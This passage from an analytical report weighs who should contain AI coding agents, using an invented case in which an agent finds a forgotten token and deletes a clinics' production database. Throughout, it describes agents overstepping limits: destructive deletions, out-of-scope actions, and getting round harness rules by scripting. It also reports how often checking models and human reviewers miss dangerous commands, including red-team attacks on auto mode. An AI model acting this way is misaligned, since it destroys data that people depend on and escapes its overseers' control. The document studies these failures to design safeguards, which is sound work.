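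Nagashima's setup uses virtual machines, which are a simpler way to make containment independent of the harness. It installs Codex, Claude Code, OpenCode and Aider together behind the same boundary, although OpenCode and Aider have no sandbox of their own. Main account passwords and recovery keys stay on the host. An agent with administrator rights can turn off the firewall inside the virtual machine, so the host has to enforce any network limit that must withstand a hostile agent.

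Nagashima has not yet measured the system's performance or tested its defences. The paper cites other studies in which the Linux kernel compiled at 95.9% of normal speed under the same virtualisation software, and a set of scientific programs slowed by 6%. Nagashima's small research group has used the system in four projects and found the upkeep manageable. A platform maker could spare other users much of that work by shipping such a machine ready to use.

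### Unwanted deletions and remote services

An operating system can block a deletion but has no information about whether the user wanted it. Deleting old build files is the same operation as deleting the only copy of the source code. NVIDIA recommends letting agents read and write freely in their workspace, except for configuration files, so a sandbox that follows this advice would allow both. In Zhao's imitation of existing sandboxes, all ten attempts to destroy files in the workspace succeeded.

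Having agents work on a copy protects files well, because a deletion can be reversed until somebody approves it. Leases weaken this protection by letting one approval cover several tasks. In Zhao's controlled tests, a single approval covered the changes from 50 tasks. Even during a lease, Aegis OS still requires a person to approve changes to build scripts and similar files.

An operating system maker would also need help from vendors to know which files are dangerous. NVIDIA wants to stop agents from changing their own configuration files, because some harnesses run commands from those files outside the sandbox. The files' names and locations differ between harnesses, and any new release could change them.

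The clinics' database would have been harder to protect, because the command to delete it left the developer's computer over an encrypted connection to an approved destination, like any other traffic to that destination. Windows could have enforced a rule against reading the file that held the token, but only if someone had known the token was there.

Aegis OS goes further than an ordinary sandbox. The agent receives a placeholder instead of the real token, and the proxy inserts the token only into kinds of request that the user has allowed. A token registered only for reading could not have deleted the database. But nobody had registered the forgotten token, so the deletion would probably still have gone through. The token was in the project folder, so Aegis OS would have copied it into the agent's workspace. The proxy searches web addresses and request bodies for leaked secrets, but programs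 usually send tokens in a separate header. It also cannot read many encrypted connections without extra setup.

### Linux has no single maker

A duty on operating system makers would clearly fall on Microsoft for Windows and Apple for macOS. Linux has no single maker, because the kernel's developers write isolation features such as Landlock and namespaces, a separate project maintains the sandboxing tool Bubblewrap, and each distribution, such as Ubuntu or Debian, chooses what to include and which settings to use.

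These choices can conflict. Ubuntu 24.04 by default restricts the namespaces that Bubblewrap needs, because they give ordinary programs access to parts of the kernel that attackers have exploited. Zhao had to relax this restriction to test Aegis OS. Anyone who deploys Aegis OS on Ubuntu must do the same or install a security profile that exempts Bubblewrap. Ubuntu's default is reasonable for most users, but it interferes with a sandbox that would protect people who run coding agents.

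Companies such as Canonical, which publishes Ubuntu, could take on a duty to resolve conflicts like this, since they control the defaults and sell support. Volunteer distributions are in much the same position as Aider's volunteer maintainers. Where agents run on Linux in the cloud, whoever configures the machine has more control over the agents than the distribution does.

### Control over one's own computer

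App isolation on phones came with restrictions on owners. Apple decides which apps most iPhone owners can install, and its rules bar most apps from downloading and running new code. Coding agents and programmers constantly write and run new code, so applying these rules to laptops would block the agents and much of their users' own work.

An operating system maker responsible for every agent on its system would have a reason to restrict agents more than safety requires. It might also favour its own products. Microsoft owns GitHub, whose Copilot competes with Claude Code and Codex, so competitors would have reason to worry if Windows required Microsoft's approval to run an agent.

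A milder option is a default limit that the owner can remove. But an agent running under the owner's account may be able to remove it too, so changing the limit has to require something the agent doesn't have, such as a password or access to another account. Nagashima's design meets this condition by running the agent in a virtual machine whose outer limits the agent cannot change. The owner keeps full control of the host, but has to give up some memory and disk space and maintain the virtual machine.

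## The case for the enterprises that deploy agents

An operating system can enforce a rule against opening a file or contacting a server, but somebody has to write the rule. In the invented case, only the booking company could have written a good one. It knew, or could have found out, which storage volume held the clinics' database. Its staff created the forgotten token and decided what it could do. The company also ran its own network and let its developers use a coding agent.

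The company also decides how much autonomy to allow. If it keeps the gains from unattended work while somebody else pays for the losses, it will probably allow too much.

An enterprise that deploys a coding agent is in a similar position to an employer. Employers answer for their staff's mistakes at work partly because they choose the staff, give them access and profit from what they do. Few employers would give a new engineer full control of production on the first day, but an agent has that control if it inherits a senior developer's access. But an enterprise cannot retrain Claude or GPT in the way that an employer can train a careless engineer or dismiss them, and thousands of other companies use the same model with the same faults. The case for holding enterprises responsible is therefore stronger for the access they give an agent than for how it behaves.

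### Official guidance

Governments have written much of their advice on agents for the organisations that run them. In May 2026 six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026). The six include the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The guidance directs its design advice mainly at the companies that build agents. Its advice on deployment and operation is for both vendors and operators, so it does not make one party solely responsible for containment.

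Its firmest advice is that organisations adopting agents should never give them broad or unrestricted access, and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Some companies already go well beyond that. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has given Claude Code to all 550 employees and connected it to core systems for sales, customer support and data. The article is a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, so it features satisfied customers.

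Singapore puts more of the duty on the enterprise. IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, wrote its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. IMDA asks those organisations to define their vendors' responsibilities, so in practice the enterprise has to negotiate for any share it wants the vendor to take. According to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's summary, the organisations and people responsible remain accountable for what their agents do.

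IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously watch large numbers of agents. It wants humans to approve significant steps, including irreversible actions such as deleting a database, and organisations to check that this approval still works. Since a reviewer who approves every request within a second is probably not reading them, the May 2026 version suggests monitoring how often reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take to respond.

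The US has a plan but not yet a document for coding agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls. In August 2025 it proposed "overlays", which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of AI system. It plans separate overlays for organisations that use agents and for AI developers, so both would have duties. According to DHInsights, the overlay for single agents would cover coding assistants that act within a company's environment. However, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, showed in October 2026 that the only overlay to have reached even an outline was the one for predictive AI. (The title follows an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage.)

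None of this guidance binds private companies, but it shows that the agencies expect enterprises to do much of the work of containing agents. No agency accepts buying a well-defended agent as a substitute.

### The controls, in the order a company would apply them

Central settings, like those OpenAI uses for its own staff, come first because they take the least work. They can require a sandbox, block bypass mode, and list commands the agent may never run. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, block the most dangerous commands outright, including recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything in it. Auto mode's checking model then checks the rest. A list like this blocks only the commands somebody thought to include, and an agent can delete the same folder with a short script.

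Next, the company replaces the access that agents inherit with a separate identity for each agent and a token that covers one task and expires when the task ends. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend both steps. A separate identity also lets the company cut off an agent without locking out the developer. Changing the policy doesn't cancel old tokens, so somebody also has to search the company's code and cloud accounts for existing tokens and cancel them.

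The third step is to separate test systems from production, ideally in different cloud accounts, so that a token from one grants no access to the other. The company then has to pay for two copies of many systems, and it faces pressure to make exceptions because some faults appear only with real data.

Companies can limit agents' outbound traffic by routing it through a proxy that allows only approved destinations. Gusto, a business software company, runs a proxy between its agents and their add-on servers to restrict the tools and inspect the prompts. Many cloud services also let a customer accept administrative requests only from chosen network addresses, such as those of its deployment system, so that a token found on a laptop cannot be used from that laptop.

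The company can also create a disposable virtual machine for each task. It should build the machine from the shared code repository, not from a developer's own folder, which may contain forgotten tokens.

The company then requires a second approver for destructive changes. The rule has to be set in the cloud account, because an agent can bypass a rule in the harness by contacting the cloud provider through a script. Amazon introduced peer review for production access after an outage that involved its own coding agent. ASD's ACSC and its partners add that the people who design or operate the system, not the AI, should decide which actions need human approval. Auto mode fits this advice only if the company writes some fixed rules of its own. Garner's platform engineering manager, Evan Magnussen, did so for one kind of action when he stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people.

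Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he told Vorwerck. The habit is sensible, but it depends on one person remembering to do it, and he is checking his own agent's work.

Backups need a separate account, with credentials that no agent and few employees hold. Many storage services can also block anyone from deleting a copy before a set date. The company should practise restoring its data, since an untested backup may be incomplete.

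Logs come last because they prevent the least, although a company that watches them live can sometimes stop an agent partway through. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an agent that installs security updates and has permission to write almost anywhere. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The agencies therefore want agents to have no write access to logs, and want a person to review any request to delete them. They also admit that agents' logs are often so long and repetitive that it is hard to find anything useful in them.

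The table applies each control to the invented case.

| Control | Effect on the clinics' database |
|---|---|
| Central settings | A rule against searching for tokens might stop the agent; a compulsory sandbox with network access would not |
| Short-lived, narrow credentials | The old token has expired, so the deletion fails |
| Separate test and production accounts | The database survives if the token came from the test account |
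| Network limits | A list of destinations does not help, but refusing administrative requests from laptops does |
| Disposable machine | No help if the token is in the shared repository |
| Second approver | The deletion waits for a person, unless the token can also remove the approval rule |
| Separate backups | The agent deletes the database and the company restores it |
| Logs | The loss is the same, but the company can find out which token the agent used |

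Narrowing the agent's credential is the most reliable way to break the chain. Several other controls also depend on it, because an agent holding a token with authority over everything can switch off an approval rule or lift a network limit. A company that could manage only two of the eight controls should probably choose narrow credentials and separate backups. Neither requires predicting what the agent will do, and of the four parties that might bear the duty, only the enterprise could have put them in place.

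### Small firms and unapproved tools

A ten-person company cannot do everything in the official guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners, which lists well over a hundred practices, including fresh cryptographic proof of an agent's identity before every privileged action. A company with one engineer has no second person who understands a change well enough to approve it. Coding agents also let people with little or no programming experience publish complete applications. Jha and colleagues cite an audit that found at least one security vulnerability in more than 90% of 200 applications built mainly by describing them to an AI. People who cannot see a flaw in their program are unlikely to know what its access tokens control.

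Larger companies don't always want to build these protections either. Before Anthropic released auto mode, Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, wrote his own version. It sent each proposed action to a small model, approved the routine 90% automatically and passed anything sensitive to a person. He dropped his when auto mode came out. If a company with Nuro's engineers would rather use the vendor's version, it makes little sense to expect every small firm to write its own.

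But the most useful controls are among the simpler ones. Cancelling old tokens and putting backups in a second account take some care but no research. A firm that can't manage that can still keep its agents away from production, which takes no special skill, though the firm loses some of the benefit of using them.

Unapproved tools are harder to control through central settings. A policy for Claude Code has no effect on a developer who installs Aider and pays for a model with a personal account. The company may not learn that the developer is using the tool until something goes wrong. Garner gets telemetry, the automatic reports that show what the agents are doing, only from the tool it supplies. Magnussen told Vorwerck that it would be "very dangerous" to let everyone at Garner build their own workflows without telemetry.

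Credentials and backups work much better here. A cloud provider checks a token the same way whichever program sends it, so a token with narrow permissions limits an unapproved agent as well as an approved one. The company might fairly blame a developer who broke the rules on tools, but it would have less excuse if that developer's everyday access was enough to destroy the production database.

### Changing defaults and audits

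Even if a company sets up its controls properly, the product can change afterwards. According to Vorwerck, when Anthropic made auto mode the default, Claude began to work nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. If a company relied on its developers seeing each command and had not fixed the mode in its central settings, an update could remove that check without anyone at the company deciding to. The change may have made many customers safer, since in Anthropic's own evaluations, the checking model caught more dangerous actions than developers did, but it also replaced a control they had assessed with one they hadn't.

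IMDA recommends formal procedures for managing changes because a small change can have outsized effects. A company can follow this advice only if it learns of a vendor's change in time. At a minimum, the vendor should give notice and let customers keep the old setting while they test the new one, since customers cannot arrange either for themselves.

Audits do not yet account for agents either. Many business customers ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses the supplier's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. One criterion covers how a company authorises, tests and approves changes to its software, data and infrastructure. Companies commonly satisfy it with records showing that one employee wrote a change and another approved it, though the criterion does not explicitly require a human author.

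With a coding agent, those records can mislead. If the agent submits a change under its own identity and the developer who assigned the task approves it, the records show an author and a separate approver, even though the only person involved approved work they had ordered. The deletion in the invented case would not appear in these records because the agent sent the command directly to the cloud provider. An auditor testing the company's access controls might have found the forgotten token, but only if the sample included it. The clinics could have read a clean report without learning what the booking company's agents could delete.

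ASD's ACSC and its partners say that governance designed for people does not always work for agents, so a company has reason to keep better records than its auditor requests. Monroy gives another reason in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*: jurors may treat an agent's unexpected behaviour as something the company should have foreseen.

### Who should pay: the exchange at Reuters NEXT

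At the Reuters NEXT conference in New York in early December 2026, executives disagreed about the cost of AI-related security failures. They were discussing criminals who use AI to attack companies, not agents that exceed their instructions. Hackers had recently used AI to break into more than 100 companies' websites within a few weeks.

The head of Kraft Heinz said that AI companies could not simply regulate themselves and that the creators of these models should bear more responsibility, though he was unsure who should ultimately pay, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *AI网络攻击激增 企业高管质疑科技巨头责任归属* (2026). The head of UPS put more of the duty on businesses like her own. UPS holds 70 petabytes of data and has to answer for it if something goes wrong, though she also thought AI companies should share responsibility for security costs. Google's representative compared the question to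 whether computer makers are liable for crimes that people commit with their machines, according to InternetUA's *Компанії сперечаються, хто має платити за збитки від AI-атак* (2026).

The UPS position applies to runaway agents with little change, since a company that holds other people's data has to protect it from its own tools as well as from criminals. The Kraft Heinz position fits less well, because a company under attack did not choose the attacker's AI, while the booking company chose its coding agent and gave it access. The clinics and their patients have a better claim to that argument, since they did not choose the agent. Google's comparison fits worst, because it depends on a criminal deciding to misuse the machine. When an overeager agent deletes a database, nobody has used it to commit a crime, and the decision to delete came from the vendor's own product.

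## The case for individual developers, and the evidence on approval prompts

An enterprise can write the policy, but an individual developer starts each session, writes the request, and chooses the folder and usually the mode. The agent gets whatever access that developer's account has. In the invented case, the developer could have told the agent to stop and ask if a login failed. Perhaps nobody else at the company knew about the session.

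Bypass mode is the clearest example of a personal choice. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's settings cannot turn it on, and a session that starts with such a setting opens in manual mode. The user has to request bypass mode, and one of the options for doing so has "dangerously" in its name.

Professionals also answer for their tools. A surveyor who reports a wrong boundary cannot blame the instrument, because choosing and checking instruments is part of the job. Product Talk's *How to Use Claude Code Safely* applies this standard even to people without technical training: "You are responsible for putting guardrails on Claude."

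Finally, adults may take risks with their own property. Someone who runs an agent without limits on a personal laptop and loses a folder of old projects has harmed only themselves. This is a good argument for hobbyists, but they are only some of the people who use coding agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About 38% worked on production systems, 49% on projects with sensitive data, and 32% on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. The developer in the invented case could accept a risk to the laptop, but not on behalf of the clinics' patients.

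All of these arguments assume that the person at the keyboard can do the job.

### How people answer permission prompts

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar prompts. The 97% approval rate that Anthropic reported in August 2026 suggests approval fatigue but does not prove it, since most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve those too. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. A plan describes what the agent will build, which users can compare with what they wanted, so they do reject proposals when they have a basis for judging them.

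Many users arrange to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules are broad enough to let the agent run any script in a language such as Python. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had used bypass mode or told Claude Code to stop prompting them about shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

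Developers report similar habits themselves. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Only 47.7% said they read prompts carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and people probably understate this. One interviewee called careful reading exhausting. Another said prompts defeat the purpose of a fast tool when "every 10 seconds I have to click something". However, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which are the ones that matter most.

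The survey by Wu and colleagues is less reassuring about dangerous requests. Of seven kinds of action, including destructive commands and reading secrets, 64% of developers often approved at least one without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who reviewed code carefully and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%, against 43% of those who knew of none), even after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents. This gives little reason to expect much from warnings and training, though it doesn't show that knowledge makes people careless.

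On a more charitable reading, experienced users have replaced one kind of supervision with another. Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions in February 2026, and Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users stop approving each step but interrupt the agent more often. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), full automatic approval rises from about 20% among new users to over 40% among experienced ones, while interruptions rise from 5% to 9% of turns.

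Watching an agent and interrupting it works well when the agent is slowly going wrong, but a person cannot interrupt a deletion that takes a second. Interrupting also seems to catch mostly problems other than risky commands. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task, and 34% because it is about to run a risky command.

Even a careful user cannot judge some approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had allowed actions to run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information; some reports fell into both groups. Prompts usually show a command but not its effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises everything inside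 the script. Vendors write the prompts, so they are responsible for at least part of this failure.

Extra effort doesn't necessarily help either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents' work. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

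### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic published the largest direct comparison of people and a checking model in August 2026, when it announced auto mode as the default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command could not run. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it.

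The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed.

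| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed. If every command had needed approval from both the tester and the checking model, the share stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. At least with prompts like these, a user's approval adds very little protection beyond the model's check.

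The figures warrant caution. Anthropic commissioned the study of its own product. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Developers whose own database is at stake would probably do better than 13.6%. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline from 17% to 5% compares different people at different points. The study also gives no figure for how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

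More importantly, the study compared two ways of judging a command but left out the option of limiting what the command could reach. Anthropic also offers that option. According to *Beyond permission prompts*, when Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, a proxy outside the sandbox can check that the agent sends code only to the configured branch of the repository.

The programmer Simon Willison accepted that constant approval requests do not keep people safe, but pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection and preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

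Anthropic also supports its study with data from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user did not explicitly request, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because an AI model graded the sessions and users chose their own modes. People may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, which would raise the rate of harmful actions in that mode no matter how well they reviewed the agent's requests.

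An independent experiment suggests that people can do considerably better than 13.6% under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven of the actions, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet, went beyond the assigned task. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any data, recipient or amount of money involved.

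| Arrangement | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and passes the rest to the person | 53.9% |
| The person writes standing rules in advance | About 40% |

The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because Yan's participants saw only 18 actions, more than a third of which were unrequested, and most of the harms were mild. But the result suggests that the number and wording of prompts, which vendors control, affect how well people review them. The second arrangement also differs from Anthropic's auto mode, because the model could not block anything. It passed all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved almost half of them.

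The standing rules did worst, which counts against the hope that users will protect themselves by setting policies. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 81% of their rules. When the assistant then asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two-thirds of the time.

### How often the checking model errs

Published error rates for auto mode range from under 6% to 81%. The highest comes from the first independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026). They wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted targets, the extent of possible damage or the level of risk was not. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, later ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex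 and Qwen Code.

| Test of Claude Code's auto mode | What the test contained | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 overeager actions from employees' sessions | 17% |
| Anthropic's tester study, August 2026 | 1,053 prompts with a clearly dangerous command | 11% |
| Apollo Research, reported by Anthropic in August 2026 | Artificial attacks inserted into real coding sessions | 12% before changes, 7% after |
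| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | Actions from 128 ambiguous requests | 81% |
| Yang and colleagues, November 2026 | 24 out-of-scope actions from the same requests | 54% |

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing auto mode and shared its successful attacks with Anthropic, which then gave the checking model more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo repeated the test with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The revised model caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version caught. Anthropic says the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% figure is not an estimate for ordinary work.

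The 81% figure is so high partly because Ji and colleagues counted actions that auto mode allows without sending them to the checking model. These made up 36.8% of the actions that changed something. Among the 160 actions the model did review, it missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used very different work.

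Most of the remaining gap comes from limits the user didn't state. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose files. The answer key allows deleting only the user's own files, but the agent proposes to delete a colleague's, and the checking model approves. Across the three products, Yang and colleagues found that 132 of 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, and no checker can reliably enforce unstated rules.

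They then added a statement of the limits to each request and gave the checkers the same recorded actions again.

| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Legitimate actions blocked, original request | Legitimate actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

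Claude Code's starting figure is 67% here but 54% in the earlier table because the checking model gave different answers when rerun on the same 24 actions. Switching to stronger checking models did not reliably help. Stating the limits also changed what the agents did. When all three repeated the full set of tasks with the limits in the request, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

These are the best conditions a user could create, since the researchers took the limits from the answer key and real users would forget some. Even so, the results indicate that individuals contribute most at the beginning of the process rather than the end. People are poor at inspecting the hundredth command, but they know whose files they meant and can say so in one sentence before the agent starts.

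The effect of that sentence depends on the vendor. If the developer in the invented case had written "Don't touch production," the checking model would still have seen a deletion command containing only an identifier, without the agent's earlier output to explain it. Yang and colleagues tested a similar situation with nine models, using a procedure based on Qwen Code's checker. When the limits were stated, the checkers missed 60% of out-of-scope requests to cancel a job by its identifier if the agent's earlier output was withheld, and 4% if it was included. An instruction to use only the credentials supplied for the task would probably have worked better, because the checking model could have compared it with the agent's commands.

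Codex shows another way a vendor's design can weaken a user's instruction. In one run with the limits stated, its checker rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions low for authorisation but still approved 16 of them. For nearly all of those 16, its explanation cited limited or reversible effects.

### Users who cannot program

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps, not just Claude Code. Many people who use those apps have never written a program. The argument that professionals are responsible for their tools doesn't apply to these users, because they claim no expertise.

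The advice users get can be almost impossible to follow. Product Talk tells them never to let Claude do anything on their computer that they do not understand, and to refuse whenever they are unsure. Taken literally, this would require someone who cannot read shell commands to refuse nearly all of them. NineTwoThree's *Claude Cowork Safety* quotes Willison's objection about Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. He thinks it is unfair to tell "regular non-programmer users" to watch for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection.

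*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) calls the problem "responsibility misalignment". The agent does most of the design and programming, but the user is still supposed to handle security review, deployment and maintenance. In the study, asking for a "production-ready" program and installing a set of security instructions for the agent each substantially reduced vulnerabilities in the finished code. Users can take either step, but only if they know it exists, and a vendor could build similar instructions into the product for everyone.

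Non-programmers can still make decisions that don't require reading commands. They know which folders hold their only copy of something and which accounts they would hate to lose, and they can keep the agent away from both. Yan's participants had no software background and still refused most of the unrequested actions when they had to approve each one. It seems fair to ask such users to decide whether a command's consequences are acceptable, provided that the vendor first explains what those consequences are.

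### When a model decides for the user

When Anthropic launched auto mode, it wrote that Claude "makes permission decisions on your behalf". But its documentation still makes users responsible for reviewing commands, even though in auto mode a command may run before the user has seen it.

The duty to prevent a bad action should go with the power to approve it. In manual mode the user has that power, even if they use it badly. In auto mode the vendor's model approves actions, so the vendor should be responsible for how well it does so. The tester study makes it hard for Anthropic to argue otherwise, because if people catch about 5% of the dangerous commands that the model misses, asking them to watch for its mistakes will prevent very little harm.

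The vendor bears more of the duty when auto mode is the default than when users have to seek it out. One objection is that users choose auto mode and can leave it at any time. Some users do make that choice carefully. Kai Zhou at Nuro runs three or four sessions in auto mode at once but, according to Vorwerck, goes back to approving actions when Claude Code reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. Someone who opens Claude Code for the first time and finds auto mode already on has not made that choice, and probably does not know how often the checking model errs.

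The user also keeps some duties in auto mode. The user still writes the request, chooses the folder and puts the credentials on the machine, and is responsible for the decision to overrule a block. Anthropic says that Claude Code automatically goes back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. The user then has to judge an agent that has repeatedly tried things the vendor's model considered dangerous, but those blocks are a good reason to read the next prompt.

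In bypass mode, no model takes over, so the duty stays with the person who turned the checks off. But few individual developers could afford to compensate a company and its customers for a lost production database.

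## Dividing the duty: shared responsibility in cloud security

No individual developer, vendor, operating system maker or enterprise can contain a coding agent alone. Cloud computing raised a similar problem, because a company that rents a server shares control of it with the server's owner. Cloud providers responded with the shared-responsibility model, a written division of security duties between provider and customer. Several organisations have since adapted the model for AI.

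### Who secures what in the cloud

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides security duties with its customers under its *Shared Responsibility Model*. AWS handles security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, hardware, network and software that run its services. The customer handles security "in" the cloud, which covers whatever it puts there and how it sets that up.

How responsibility is divided between the provider and the customer depends on what the customer rents. The last row of the table comes from Google Cloud's *Shared responsibility shared fate*, which describes the same pattern for Google's services.

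| What the customer rents | What the provider secures | What the customer secures |
|---|---|---|
| A virtual machine, such as Amazon EC2 | Buildings, hardware, network, and the software that divides the hardware into virtual machines | Operating system, programs, firewall settings, data and access |
| A managed platform, such as Amazon's S3 storage | All of that, plus the operating system and the platform | Data, encryption choices and access |
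| Finished software, such as Google's office programs | Nearly everything, including the program itself | The data it stores and who can reach it |

The provider and the customer share some tasks, such as patching. AWS fixes flaws in its own infrastructure, and EC2 customers install updates on the systems they run there.

The customer is responsible for data and access in every row. In the invented case, the cloud provider that stored the clinics' database would therefore hold the booking company responsible for the deletion, even though an agent sent the command. The company decided what the token could do, and the provider's systems correctly carried out a command that came with a valid token.

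### The Capital One breach

In July 2019 the American bank Capital One announced that a hacker had broken into its systems on AWS and stolen the data of about 98 million Americans and six million people in Canada.

The attack depended on AWS's metadata service, a local service that gives temporary credentials to programs on an EC2 server so that programmers don't have to store passwords there. Only software on the server can contact this service, but Capital One had misconfigured a firewall, and the attacker could make it forward requests from outside, a technique called server-side request forgery (SSRF). The credentials also carried wider permissions than the bank probably intended. As in the invented case, a credential was within reach and had more permissions than its job needed.

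AWS blamed the customer's firewall settings and broad permissions. CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services* quotes a letter from AWS's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, who wrote that SSRF "was not the primary factor". He said the attacker could have reached the data in other ways, and that AWS gave customers clear guidance on SSRF and sold a firewall that could block it.

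Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon. They wrote that Google had built mandatory protection against such attacks in 2013 and Microsoft in 2017, and that a researcher had demonstrated the weakness in AWS in 2014. They concluded that Amazon "shares some responsibility" for the theft (Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden and Warren to FTC*). AWS called their letter baseless.

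The settlement lawyers mention only one regulator's penalty in the American case, an $80 million fine that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) imposed on Capital One. The OCC (2020) faulted the bank for failing to assess the risks properly before moving to the cloud and for correcting the problems too slowly. Fox Rothschild's *Capital One Fined $80M for Shoddy Public Cloud Security* (2020) adds that the failures included the design of network security controls. Because the OCC supervises national banks, its fine is weak evidence about Amazon's share of the fault. The money went to the US Treasury, so it did not compensate the victims.

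The victims sued both companies in more than 60 lawsuits, which a federal judicial panel consolidated in a Virginia court. Mealey's (2020) reported that in September 2020 the judge let negligence and other claims against Capital One and AWS proceed in part or in full. The case ended in a $190 million settlement, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2022) approved while both companies' requests for a ruling without trial were still pending. Moore & Van Allen's *Capital One Reaches $190 Million Settlement* notes that the deal released both AWS and Capital One from further claims. No court therefore decided how much of the fault belonged to each. PR Newswire's *Capital One 2019 Data Breach Class Action* (2026) reported that Capital One would also pay C$35 million to Canadian victims outside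 Quebec if a court approved.

### What AWS changed

In November 2019 AWS released a second version of the metadata service. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that a program must first send an unusual kind of request to obtain a secret session token, then include that token in every request for credentials. AWS found that the vast majority of the misconfigured firewalls it studied would not pass on the first request. The service also refuses requests that carry a header typical of forwarded traffic, and by default the network discards the token if it travels beyond the server.

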